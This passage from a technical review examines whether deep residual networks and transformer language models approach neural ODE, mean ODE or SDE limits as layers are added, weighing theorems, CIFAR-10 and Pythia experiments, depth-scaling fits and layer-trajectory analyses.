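**The smooth activation.** ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero, and Marion and colleagues show that this kink can destroy the smoothness of the weights across layers. In their counterexample, the network has L layers, the hidden state is one number, and the update is (1/L)·ReLU(wₗh). The weights start at 1/L and −1/L in alternate layers, so neighbouring weights differ by only 2/L. The network is trained to multiply a positive input by a constant, say e. In the layers with negative weights, ReLU outputs zero and the gradient is zero, so those weights never change. The other weights move to about 2, so neighbouring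 weights end up about 2 apart however many layers the network has.

Training with ReLU has made the weights in this example rough, but the hidden state still approaches a smooth path. Half of the layers multiply it by 1 + 2/L and the rest leave it unchanged, so on average it follows the ODE dh/ds = h.

The constant in the bound on D grows exponentially with training time. With c₁ = c₂ = 1 and a training time of 10, the bound is about 22,000/L, which is too large to be useful for a network with 100 layers. It is also far too pessimistic in practice. Marion and colleagues trained networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for 500 steps on 100 random input–output pairs, and used a network with 16,384 layers to approximate the limit. The largest difference between neighbouring layers fell as 1/L, as predicted, but grew much more slowly with training time than the bound allows. In a separate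 run with 64 layers and 80,000 steps, a randomly chosen weight still varied smoothly across the layers as the loss went to zero.

### Smooth and independent starts on real images

Marion and colleagues also used stochastic gradient descent to train convolutional networks with 256 residual layers on CIFAR-10. These networks had the factor 1/L and ordinary batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside each layer. The table gives medians over five runs.

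| Activation | Starting weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Smooth after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same in every layer | 56.5% | 59.8% | Yes |
| None | Independent | 56.1% | 59.6% | No |
| GELU | Same in every layer | 80.5% | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 89.8% | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 97.4% | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 98.4% | 88.4% | No |

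Marion and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, from plots of individual weights. Only networks with a smooth initialization and an activation function without a kink kept smooth weights, which agrees with the theory. The same pattern held under stochastic gradient descent and batch normalization, though the proofs cover neither.

With GELU, the smooth start lowered test accuracy by almost six points. It lowered training accuracy even more, so overfitting can't explain the gap. One likely reason is that identical layers all begin with the same few random features, whereas 256 independent layers begin with 256 different sets. Training the smooth network has to create that variety.

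Marion and colleagues conclude that the networks with rough weights do not discretize a neural ODE. This is true if the ODE's weights must be a smooth function of depth-time, but plots of weights cannot rule out a mean ODE, in which the hidden state follows an average over very different layers. Following earlier work, Marion and colleagues suggest that an SDE is the likely limit when the layers' initial weights are independent. But in networks with the factor 1/L, the random parts of the updates should average out as layers are added, so a mean ODE is the more natural candidate.

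### Transformers trained with AdamW

The 2026 theorem by Gibson and Reisinger comes closer to ordinary practice because it starts from independent weights. Its limit is a mean ODE, so the weights themselves stay rough.

AdamW, the optimizer in this theorem, differs from gradient descent in two ways. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, and it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. The division means that a weight moves by roughly the same amount whether its gradients are large or small. The learning rate therefore has less need to grow with depth than in the theorems about gradient descent. (Gibson and Reisinger still rescale the gradients, because a small constant in AdamW's denominator would otherwise dominate once the gradients became tiny.)

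Weight decay solves a problem specific to attention. An attention head multiplies several weight matrices together, so its gradient can grow with the cube of the weights. Gibson and Reisinger estimate that directly extending earlier proofs would give error bounds that grow triply exponentially with the number of training steps. With AdamW, the normalized step can move a weight w by at most ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is a constant, while decay pulls it back by ηλ|w|, where λ is the decay coefficient. Decay exceeds the largest possible step once |w| is above c/λ, which is 10 if c = 1 and λ = 0.1. All the weights therefore stay in one bounded region throughout training, provided they start in a bounded region. Uniform and truncated Gaussian starting weights meet this condition, but ordinary Gaussian ones do not.

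The final error bound depends on the number of training steps, even though the region containing the weights does not. Gibson and Reisinger expect that the result can be extended to unlimited training. So far, the theorem covers a fixed number of steps as depth increases, whereas larger models are usually trained for longer.

### Measuring the weights of very deep networks

Before these theorems appeared, Cohen, Cont and colleagues had tested the ODE limit experimentally in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021). They noted that the limit requires a factor like 1/L and weights that approach a smooth function of depth-time, and that nobody had verified either in trained networks. Their fully connected networks use the block

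hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + δₗ·σ(Aₗhₗ + bₗ),

in which training adjusts the factor δₗ along with the weights. The tanh networks have one δ for all layers. The ReLU networks have a separate δₗ for each layer, because ReLU never outputs a negative number, and a single positive δ would only let the coordinates of the hidden state increase.

One task used artificial data with ten coordinates, generated by a 100-step residual system whose weights vary smoothly with depth. The other used MNIST digits, which an untrained convolutional network had reduced to 25 numbers each. Cohen and colleagues trained networks of many depths with stochastic gradient descent and then analyzed the weights as follows:

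- They estimated how fast the weights shrink with depth. If Aₗ has a typical size of L^(−r) and the layers mostly agree, the sum of all the Aₗ grows as L^(1−r).
- They multiplied the weights by L^r to undo the shrinking and found the largest difference between neighbouring layers. If this goes to zero as L grows, the rescaled weights approach a continuous function of depth-time.
- Otherwise, they split the weights into a smooth trend and a noise part, and checked whether the sum of the squared weights stays bounded, as it does for the steps of a Brownian motion.

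They also trained convolutional ResNets on CIFAR-10. The results fell into three groups.

| Network | Data and depth | Trained weights | Limit that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | Artificial, 3 to 10,321; MNIST, 3 to 942 | Smooth after rescaling | Linear ODE |
| Fully connected, ReLU | The same | Smooth trend plus noise | Possibly an SDE |
| Convolutional, ReLU | CIFAR-10, 8 to 121 | Sparse across layers | Neither |

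#### Smooth weights and a linear limit

In the tanh networks, δ shrank as L^(−0.7), and the weights shrank as L^(−0.2) on MNIST and L^(−0.3) on the artificial data. After rescaling, the largest difference between neighbouring layers fell as 1/√L, and removing what little noise remained did not affect the loss. The weights became smooth without a penalty on differences between layers like the one Thorpe and van Gennip used.

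The size of an update depends on both δ and A, and here their exponents add up to about 1, so updates are of order 1/L. On the artificial data, Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement with three learning rates and three batch sizes. With a batch size of 32, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 changed the exponent of δ from 0.73 to 0.55 and that of the weights from 0.29 to 0.43. Across all nine combinations, the two exponents summed to between 0.89 and 1.02. The order 1/L of the updates is therefore fairly stable, but how it divides between δ and the weights changes with the training settings.

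This division changes the limiting equation. Suppose that δ is L^(−p) and that the weights are L^(−r) times smooth functions A(s) and b(s), with p and r positive and adding up to 1. The update is

L^(−p)·tanh(L^(−r)·(A(s)h + b(s))).

As L grows, the quantity inside tanh shrinks to zero, where tanh(x) is close to x. The update then approaches (1/L)·(A(s)h + b(s)), and Cohen and colleagues prove that the hidden states converge to the solution of

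dh/ds = A(s)h + b(s).

This linear ODE can only multiply its input by a matrix and add a shift, so in the limit the residual layers can no longer compute anything nonlinear. In the neural ODE of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the nonlinear function stays on the right-hand side.

The nonlinearity fades slowly with depth. If A(s)h + b(s) is about 1 and r = 0.3, tanh deviates from a straight line by about 2% at 100 layers and 0.1% at 10,321. With the MNIST value of r = 0.2, the deviation is still about 2% at 942 layers. Very deep networks reached at least 99% training accuracy on the MNIST task, which a linear map of 25 numbers is unlikely to achieve. So the nonlinearity presumably still mattered in the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, and those networks had not reached the limit that their linear ODE describes.

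#### Noise that the network needs

For ReLU, only the product |δₗ|·Aₗ matters, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The trend in this product shrank with depth L, as L^(−0.8) on the artificial data and L^(−0.9) on MNIST. After rescaling to offset this shrinkage, the differences between neighbouring layers grew with depth, with exponents of 0.2 on the artificial data and 0.4 on MNIST. Noise of size 1/√L in each layer would give exponents of about 0.3 and 0.4. The sum of the squared weights stayed bounded, which also fits the steps of a Brownian motion.

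Cohen and colleagues then replaced each layer's weights with the smooth trend alone. On the artificial data, this raised the loss of the ReLU networks about tenfold, so their outputs depend on the differences between layers. But this does not show that training stored anything useful in the noise. Random starting weights push the output in some direction, and training can adjust the trend to compensate. If someone later removes the noise, the compensation remains and the output is wrong. The networks in this test took at most 160 training steps, so much of the noise may date from before training. (The MNIST networks took up to 12,000 steps and had the same combination of trend and noise.)

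Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit theorem for rough weights. The theorem allows weights in different layers to depend on each other, as they do after training, and the hidden states converge for the actual draw of the weights, not just on average over draws. If δ does not shrink with depth and the trend is of order 1/L or smaller, the limit is an SDE. If δ shrinks as L^(−p) and the trend as L^(−r), with p and r as before, the noise disappears and the hidden states follow the same linear ODE as with smooth weights, so rough weights alone do not determine the limit here either.

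This theorem does not cover the ReLU networks that motivated it. It requires an activation with three continuous derivatives, because the SDE contains a term proportional to the activation's curvature at zero. The term arises because noise of size 1/√L has squares of size 1/L, which add up over L layers instead of cancelling. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with a smoothed version and then letting the smoothing go to zero. But the curvature at zero then grows without bound, and they point out that it is not obvious that a limit exists.

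ReLU's kink also causes trouble in the original network. If the input to ReLU is noise of size 1/√L, its output is never negative and averages about 0.4/√L. Over L layers, these outputs would add up to about 0.4√L if every δₗ were 1. They can cancel only if the δₗ have different signs. Cohen and colleagues found that the trained δₗ kept switching sign throughout the network, but in their theorem δₗ is the same in all layers.

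#### A few large layers

The convolutional networks resemble the original ResNets of He and colleagues, including the second ReLU after the addition, but they omit batch normalization. They have no explicit factor that shrinks with depth. Here L counts residual blocks. The deepest network has 121, more than twice the 50 in the standard 152-layer ResNet.

As depth increased, the largest weights hardly shrank, with decay exponents of 0.1 and 0 for the two convolutions in each block. The sum of the squared weights over all layers stayed about the same, so only a few layers could have large weights. For example, if the largest layer has norm 1 and the squared norms sum to 9, at most nine layers can have norm 1, whether the network has 20 layers or 121. Cohen and colleagues call this a sparse limit.

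If a layer's weights do not shrink as the network gets deeper, its update can also stay large, and the hidden state then jumps at that layer. Solutions of the ODEs and SDEs above are continuous, so they cannot have such jumps. Making the network deeper would add layers between the jumps that barely change the hidden state, and would not divide the jumps into smaller steps.

This evidence covers a much narrower range of depths than the experiments on fully connected networks. Test error was also about the same at every depth, at 5.98% with 14 blocks and 6.37% with 121, so the extra layers helped little. Cohen and colleagues used weight decay in these runs, which shrinks weights that don't need to be large for the task. The sparse limit may therefore be typical of networks much deeper than their task requires, and less typical of networks that still benefit from more layers.

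#### Later checks

Cont, Rossier and Xu (2022), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks*, give fuller proofs and add limits for backpropagation. They are three of the four original researchers and report the same experiments, so their paper is not an independent replication. (It also gives the two exponents for the tanh weights the other way round, with 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for the artificial data.)

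Marion and colleagues, a separate group, partly checked these results with experiments on CIFAR-10. They also found that ReLU leads to rough weights, even when the weights start out smooth. But all their networks had 256 layers, so the experiments cannot show how the weights scale with depth or whether large weights become confined to a few layers.

### What training preserves

Much of the conflict between the theorems and the experiments comes from choices made before training. Sander and colleagues and Marion and colleagues fix the factor at 1/L, raise the learning rate with depth and start from smooth weights. The weights inside the activation then keep a moderate size, and the limit can be a nonlinear neural ODE. Cohen and colleagues learn the factor during training and use the same learning rate at every depth. In their tanh networks, the weights inside the activation shrink, so the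 nonlinearity disappears. The linear limit results from this setup and is weak evidence about networks whose factor and learning rate follow other rules.

Training can produce smooth weights even when the initial weights are not smooth. In the one-dimensional linear network, weights that start at 0.01 and −0.01 in alternate layers end near 1.01 and 0.99, because training adds about 1 to every weight, which is about 50 times the initial difference between neighbouring layers. The trained weights of the tanh networks could be smooth for a similar reason. Standard initialization, however, gives each layer independent weights whose size does not depend on the number of layers. If training changes these weights by no more than the initial differences between neighbouring layers, those layers remain as different as they were.

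Cohen and colleagues wrote that their results "cast doubts on the validity of the neural ODE model" for deep ResNets. The doubts are justified for the version with smooth weights, because standard networks do not start with such weights and training does not reliably produce them. The doubts are weaker for the hidden states, which can follow an ODE even when the layers' weights are initialized independently. Theorems by Chizat and by Gibson and Reisinger show this for a fixed number of training steps, with the factor 1/L and suitable learning rates.

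## Do language models take finer steps along one path when they are made deeper?

A trained network can follow an ODE even if its neighbouring layers differ, but the theorems that show this do not cover full-size language models. Researchers test whether those models approach a limit by comparing trained models with different numbers of layers. As layers are added, the change each one makes to the hidden state shrinks at roughly the rate that an ODE limit requires. But successive updates point in largely unrelated directions, so the individual layers do not look like fine steps along a smooth path, though their average could still follow one.

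### What extra layers might do

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, consider three ways in which a language model could use additional layers:

- Each layer could build a new level of abstraction, for instance by going from grammar to meaning to reasoning. A deeper model would repeat the early layers of a shallower one and add higher levels after them.
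- The layers could discretize a smooth path. A deeper model would take more and smaller steps along it.
- The layers could work by ensemble averaging. Many layers would compute similar but inaccurate versions of the same correction, and with more layers, more of the error would cancel.

If layers build levels of abstraction, simple inputs should stop changing early, and layer 5 of a shallow model should resemble layer 5 of a deep one. If layers instead follow a smooth path or average separate attempts, each layer of a deeper model should change the hidden state less. The direction of the changes distinguishes these last two cases, because neighbouring updates on a smooth path point almost the same way, while there is no reason to expect the errors of separate attempts to do so.

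### Smaller turns in deeper models

Liu and colleagues ran models from Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, on about two million tokens of web text. For each token, they measured the angle between the hidden states before and after every layer. Transformer blocks rescale the hidden state before processing it, so its direction matters more than its length.

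In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turn the hidden state by nearly 90°. The middle layers turn it by roughly 26° each for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly change in the middle layers. So there is little sign that easy tokens finish early.

Across the Pythia family, the first and last layers make large turns in models of every depth, while the average turn in the middle layers shrinks roughly as 1/L. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns in two other open families, Qwen-2.5 and OPT, except that the last layer of the OPT models does not make a large turn.

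The average turn per layer shrinks faster with depth than a simple random walk would predict. If all updates had the same length and unrelated directions, the hidden state after l layers would be about √l times as long as one update, and the next update would turn it by about 1/√l. The average turn over L layers would be about 2/√L. Going from 6 layers to 36 would therefore reduce the average turn by a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 6 under a 1/L rule. However, the deeper Pythia models are mostly wider too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

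Liu and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the next. It was typically large, which they consider inconsistent with a smooth path, but they point out that they had no reference value from a network known to follow a smooth path.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the layers of two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 14 billion. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller one's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one than a model that performs new kinds of computation.

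The result is evidence against the idea that deeper models add new levels of abstraction, since layers would then match by their number counted from the start. But it does not distinguish a smooth path from averaging. If each of L layers supplies 1/L of the same total correction, half of the correction is present halfway through any model, however erratic the individual steps are. A linear map is also a loose test of similarity, because two models could take different routes from similar inputs to similar predictions and still match best at equal relative depth.

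### How the loss falls with depth

The rate at which the loss falls with depth gives another way to compare the hypotheses. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = floor + a/width^p + b/depth^q + c/tokens^r

to data from Chinchilla, a series of language models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained in many sizes and on different amounts of text. Width is the number of coordinates in the hidden state, and tokens is the amount of training text. The best fit had q = 1.2 ± 0.3, p = 0.98 ± 0.08 and r = 0.30 ± 0.01, and its average error was 0.4% of the measured loss. With q = 1.2, doubling the depth divides the depth term by 2.3.

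The fit used 203 data points and left out the 40 with the highest losses, which came mostly from early in training. Leaving out more points gave similar exponents with larger uncertainties. When Liu and colleagues counted only the layers between the first and the last, q was 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to the value of 1 they expect from averaging.

They also repeated the original fit on 200 random resamples of the data. The depth exponent averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The original estimate's standard error was 15 times larger, so at least one of the two measures of uncertainty is probably misleading.

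The effect of depth is difficult to isolate in these data because depth and width increased together in the Chinchilla models, with depth growing roughly as width to the power 0.67. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the depth exponent is 1 in current language models generally. By their calculation, when a model's size and training data are optimally balanced, the depth term, whose exponent is q, accounts for only one-sixth of the reducible loss (the part above the floor), compared with one-third for width and half for limited training.

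The loss also changes little with the ratio of width to depth. Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio for Chinchilla is about 64, and that any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. In their main fits to Pythia and Chinchilla, they set q to 1, so the fits show that this value is compatible with the data but do not measure it. They call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive than their results on training time. A third family, Farseer, cannot be used to separate the effects of width and depth because the two are exactly proportional in its models.

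Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, even report that the loss rises beyond a certain depth. In their models with 512 coordinates, it was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. But they trained each model only once, with the same peak learning rate at every depth, and the loss fell again between 24 and 32 layers. Chance or a poorly suited learning rate could explain differences this small. (They also give two different weight counts for their 64-layer model.)

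### Students of a known teacher

To find out which exponent each hypothesis predicts, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks, the students, to imitate a deeper one, the teacher. The teacher had 128 layers with random weights, and the students had between 6 and 48 layers. All the networks used MLP blocks without attention and had 32 coordinates, so only depth limited how well the students could imitate the teacher.

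In one version of the experiment, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its hidden states followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had independent weights, and the hidden states moved roughly like a random walk. The students learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for 128 possible outputs. Liu and colleagues then fitted the students' final losses to b/L^q plus a constant.

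#### Adding up the errors

Suppose a student of the smooth teacher has learned the best possible update for every layer. Each student layer covers a depth-time of 1/L, during which the teacher's rate of change varies by order 1/L, so each layer adds an error of order 1/L². With 10 layers, each error is about 0.01, and the total is about 0.1 if the errors point in the same direction, or about √10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03 if their directions are unrelated.

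Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error in the final hidden state. The squares of these totals are 0.01 and 0.001, or 1/L² and 1/L³. Liu and colleagues treat unrelated errors as typical, so they predict an exponent of 3.

Under ensemble averaging, each layer approximates the whole transformation and contributes 1/L of it, with an error of order 1/L. If the layers' errors are unrelated, they add up to order √L · 1/L = 1/√L, and squaring this gives a loss of order 1/L. Adding layers does not reduce any error that all the layers share.

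Liu and colleagues also tested a second kind of student block, with two MLPs that imitate a more accurate integration method. This block should improve the exponent only if the student has a smooth path to follow.

| Teacher's layers | Student's block | Predicted exponent | Measured after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | One MLP | 3, or 2 if errors align | About 3 |
| Identical | Two MLPs | 5, or 4 if errors align | About 4 |
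| Independent | One MLP | 1 | About 1 |
| Independent | Two MLPs | 1 | About 1 |

The exponent reaches 3 only if training removes the part of the error that the layers have in common. Euler's method does not ensure this by itself. For dx/ds = x, every step errs in the same direction, so the total error is of order 1/L and its square is of order 1/L². With two MLPs, the measured exponent matched the prediction for aligned errors, though Liu and colleagues suggest that the deeper students had not finished training.

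#### Undertrained students

Students of the smooth teacher can also show an exponent of 1. If each layer's update still differs from the best one by a fixed proportion, the layer's error is of order 1/L instead of 1/L², and the errors add up as they do under averaging. In the experiments, the exponent started near 1 and approached 3 only late in training.

Training took much longer when Liu and colleagues made the teacher's output more sharply peaked, so that a few options received most of the probability. With the sharpest outputs, the exponent was still about 1 after 40,000 steps, and training had not converged even after 80,000.

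This makes the exponent from language models harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues argue that their formula already accounts for limited training in a separate term. However, that term adds the same amount to the loss at every depth, and in the undertrained students the added loss depended on depth. Language models also learn sharply peaked distributions, which slows training, and Liu and Gore's explanation of how the loss falls over time relies on this slowness. An exponent near 1 is therefore evidence against a smooth path that the model has learned accurately, but not against one that it has learned imperfectly.

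#### Averaging in attention layers

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers and a new lead author, shows how averaging could arise in attention. They trained simplified transformers with an explicit factor 1/L to find the two items in a list most similar to a query and return the average of their labels. With ordinary attention, which can concentrate on a few tokens, the loss fell towards a floor roughly as 1/L. Linear attention cannot concentrate this way, and adding layers beyond the first one or two did not improve the loss.

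In the model with ordinary attention, every layer reads the same unchanged list, so the output is exactly the average of L separate predictions. Let A be the mean squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the combined prediction is then

C + (A − C)/L.

If A = 1 and C = 0.2, this is 0.28 with 10 layers and 0.208 with 100. The formula holds for any average of L predictions. Peng and colleagues found by experiment that A and C settle at constant values as layers are added. Some shared error remains because attention weights vary smoothly with similarity, and it is hard to give exactly half the weight to each of two items and none to the rest.

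This model is an ensemble by design, so its results can't show that the layers of an ordinary language model form one. Peng and colleagues report similar signs of 1/L scaling in versions closer to standard transformers, where layers can build on each other's outputs.

### Could noisy updates follow a smooth path?

Weak correlation between neighbouring updates is evidence against weights that vary smoothly with depth, but the student experiments show that this test is imperfect. Neighbouring updates agreed more in students of the smooth teacher than in the other students, yet they were still far from parallel. Liu and colleagues suggest that limited training or symmetries in the network may explain this. A student can imitate a smooth path well enough to reach an exponent of about 3 even when the updates from its own layers point in quite different directions.

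The test says even less about a mean ODE, where only the average of many updates has to be smooth. For example, suppose that a network has 100 updates of length 1/100, and that the cosine of the angle between any two of them is 0.1. Each pair is then 84° apart and looks almost unrelated. The squared length of their sum is

(1 + 99 × 0.1)/100 = 0.109,

compared with 0.01 for updates that really are unrelated. About 91% of the squared movement comes from agreement that is barely visible in any single pair. With more layers, this share approaches 100%, even though the angle between neighbouring updates stays the same.

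Zhou and Bordelon found that in trained GPT-2 models, an older family of language models, the squared distance between the first and last hidden states was well above the sum of the squared updates. This means that updates at different depths partly pointed in the same direction. The sum of squared updates was still large, however, so the noise had not averaged away.

The shrinking turns in Pythia fit a mean ODE better than an SDE. If each turn is of order 1/L, the sum of the squared turns falls as 1/L, whereas under an SDE it would stay about the same. The Pythia models also differ in width, so this evidence is weaker than it would be if only depth had changed.

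The measured exponent of the loss is also consistent with a mean ODE. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) proves convergence to a mean ODE for residual networks with MLP blocks, including the usual shapes in which each layer keeps random fluctuations of a fixed relative size. Its error bound is Chizat's earlier bound plus a term that depends on the number of coordinates and on the data. In networks of the usual shapes, the sampling error is of order 1/√L. If the limiting network is close to a minimum of the loss, the extra loss depends on the square of this error, which is of order 1/L. The theorem covers only a fixed number of training steps and does not include attention, so this calculation shows only that a mean ODE could produce the measured exponent.

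Ensemble averaging can therefore be compatible with a mean ODE. In Liu and colleagues' account of averaging, each of the L layers contributes 1/L of the whole transformation plus an error. Without the errors, the hidden state would move in a straight line at constant speed from its starting point to its final value. If the errors are unrelated and of order 1/L, it stays within about 1/√L of that line. The straight-line motion follows a mean ODE whose rate of change is constant along each input's path. Averaging is incompatible with layers that each follow a smooth path closely, but the hidden states can still have a smooth limit as L grows.

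Real language models may follow a more complicated path. Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form groups with different functions, and that extra depth may enlarge each group, with averaging inside it. They support this with a causal-tracing experiment on one factual sentence. With such groups, the average path would change direction from one group to the next. They also acknowledge that they did not derive their loss formula from first principles, that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent and similar hidden states, and that they cannot yet explain why averaging would arise.

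A more direct test would use models of the same width but different depths. Researchers could align the coordinates of the separately trained networks, then average the updates over matching stretches of depth, such as the third tenth of each model. If the models approach a common mean ODE, these averages, multiplied by the number of layers L, should converge as L grows, and the noise in the rescaled averages should fall roughly as 1/√L. If the models follow an SDE, that noise should stay about the same size.

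## Do the layers of a trained transformer follow a common law of motion?

In a trained transformer, a simple map can often predict much of a layer's change to the hidden state, and different layers respond most strongly to similar directions. Neither finding establishes that the layers sample a single flow. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that a token's path through the layers follows a rule that changes at every step, because each layer has its own weights. An ODE dh/ds = F(h, s) also lets the rule change with depth-time, so separate weights don't rule out a flow. But for a flow to describe the model more simply than a list of its layers, the updates should be small, the rule should change little between neighbouring layers, and a rule fitted to some trajectories should predict others.

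### Similar states without a flow

The hidden states of neighbouring layers are usually similar, but Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that they would be similar even if the layers' updates were unrelated. The similarity is therefore not evidence of smooth motion.

They run many passages of text through a model and average the hidden states over each passage, which gives one vector per passage at every layer. To compare two layers, they use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the passages form the same arrangement at both layers, apart from a rotation, a shift or a uniform change of size, and 0 if the coordinates at one layer are uncorrelated with those at the other. With ρ(k) as the average CKA of layers that are k apart, the effective depth is

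D = L / (1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/L)·ρ(k)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. This simplifies to 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, counting each pair in both orders and each layer with itself. It ranges from 1, when all layers have the same arrangement, to L, when they are unrelated.

Now suppose that the stream starts at zero and every layer adds an update that is uncorrelated with all the others but varies across passages by the same amount. The state after j layers contains all i updates that were present after i layers, plus j − i new ones, and the CKA of the two states is i/j. Layers 20 and 21 then have a similarity of 0.95. For a given j, the values of i/j for all earlier layers add up to (j − 1)/2. Counting both orders and the layer itself gives j, and adding this over all layers gives L(L + 1)/2. Since there are L² pairs, the effective depth is

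D = 2L/(L + 1),

which is below 2 however many layers there are. With 32 layers it is 1.94, and the average similarity of neighbouring layers is 0.90, although the updates have no common direction at all.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of educational web text. Fifteen had an effective depth below this reference value.

| Model or family | Layers | Effective depth | Distance below 2L/(L + 1) |
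|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 5 models | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% |
| OLMo-2, 3 models | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.5, 5 models | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | 18% above |

Gemma's result depends on unusually long hidden states at the first token. When Gahtan and colleagues rescaled every token's state to the same length before averaging, all sixteen models fell below the reference.

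The main reason for the low values is that real updates are correlated. Adjusting the reference for the measured sizes of the updates did not close the gap. Adjusting it for their measured similarity as well reversed the gap, leaving the real states more varied than the reference predicted.

Updates that are correlated in this sense can point in different directions, because CKA ignores rotations. If one layer adds some amount along the first coordinate and the next layer adds the same amount along the second, the two updates are perpendicular for every passage, yet their CKA is 1. High similarity is therefore compatible with the large angles between successive updates that Liu and colleagues found. High similarity also doesn't require training, so an effective depth near 1 doesn't show that a model has learned a flow. With random weights, Llama-3.1-8B had an effective depth of about 1.1,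 lower than after training, while Qwen3.5-2B had about 1.5, higher than after training.

### A common path through GPT-2

A stronger test is to write down an equation of motion and check how well it predicts the hidden states. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks, ran between 3,000 and 14,000 of them through the model, and recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer.

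The paths were spread around a common average path, much more widely in some directions than in others. When Sarfati and colleagues kept only the 256 directions with the most spread at each layer, the model's predictions differed from the originals by only about 10% of the distance between predictions for unrelated texts. These 256 directions turn gradually from layer to layer, so the model still uses the whole space over its full depth.

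Sarfati and colleagues' equation predicts a state at a later layer from the state at an earlier one. It expresses the state in the bundle's main directions at the earlier layer, stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the bundle's widths at the two layers, and rotates the result into the main directions at the later layer. The errors were roughly Gaussian, with mean zero and a variance per coordinate of about 0.64·e^(0.18u), where u is the number of the later layer. They then interpolated the rotations and stretches between layers to obtain a stochastic differential equation. Simulating it from layer 12 to layer 16 gave clouds of states similar to the real ones.

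The resemblance between the clouds is weak evidence that the equation predicts individual paths. The rotation and stretch use the directions and widths of the bundle at the later layer, which come from the states that the equation is meant to predict. The extrapolated bundle therefore has the right width in every direction before noise is added, even if the map puts individual texts in the wrong places. Sarfati and colleagues also report that a linear classifier cannot separate extrapolated positions from real ones, but this is also weak evidence about individual paths.

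For individual texts, the variance of the prediction error depends on the layer where the prediction ends, not on how many layers it crosses, so predicting one layer ahead is about as inaccurate as predicting ten. In an SDE, by contrast, noise builds up from layer to layer. Leaving aside the effect of stretching, the noise that the fitted SDE adds over one layer has only about 16% of the variance measured for one-layer predictions. The continuous equation can thus approximate the spread of the bundle over several layers without describing what happens from one layer to the next. Sarfati and colleagues write that the interpolated positions "do not hold any interpretive value".

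Similar patterns appeared in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, though the final layer did not fit in Mistral or the Llama 3.2 models. In an untrained GPT-2, however, the paths were almost straight and parallel, and the noise formula failed. Training had made the motion less like a simple drift, which is another reason not to attribute smooth-looking paths to training.

### An equation tested on new tokens

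Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, fitted an equation to some trajectories and tested it on others. The models were Pythia-160M, with 12 layers, and Pythia-410M, with 24. Each trajectory belongs to one vocabulary token, such as "dog", and is the average hidden state over all the positions where "dog" comes next in the text. For the smaller model, 25,000 Wikipedia articles gave 25,268 of these trajectories. The equation is

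zₗ₊₁ = zₗ + aₗ(zₗ) + noise,

where z is the averaged state and aₗ(z) is the expected step from position z at layer l. The size and direction of the noise can also depend on z. Quemy fitted the equation to 80% of the tokens and predicted the steps of the remaining 20%.

#### How much of a step is nonlinear

The simplest choice for aₗ is an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift. After reducing the states to 16 coordinates, Quemy found that a quadratic map predicted the steps better than an affine map at every layer of both models. In Pythia-160M, the quadratic map explained a median of 83% of the variance in the steps, compared with 69% for the affine map.

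However, most of this advantage came from discarding the other 752 coordinates. Quemy replaced the model's steps with ones constructed to be affine in all 768 coordinates, apart from random errors, and kept 16 coordinates in the same way. The quadratic map again did better at every layer, with 88% of its original margin. The states form a curved cloud, so the discarded coordinates depend nonlinearly on the kept ones, and an affine step can look nonlinear without them.

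With all 768 coordinates, an affine map explained 57% to 91% of the variance in the steps of averaged trajectories, depending on the layer. A neural network, which could also fit nonlinear steps, explained only one to three percentage points more. To check how much nonlinearity such a network would miss, Quemy added a known nonlinear term to the data, and the network recovered about 55% of it. After correcting for this, the share of the step that no affine map can explain is about 3%.

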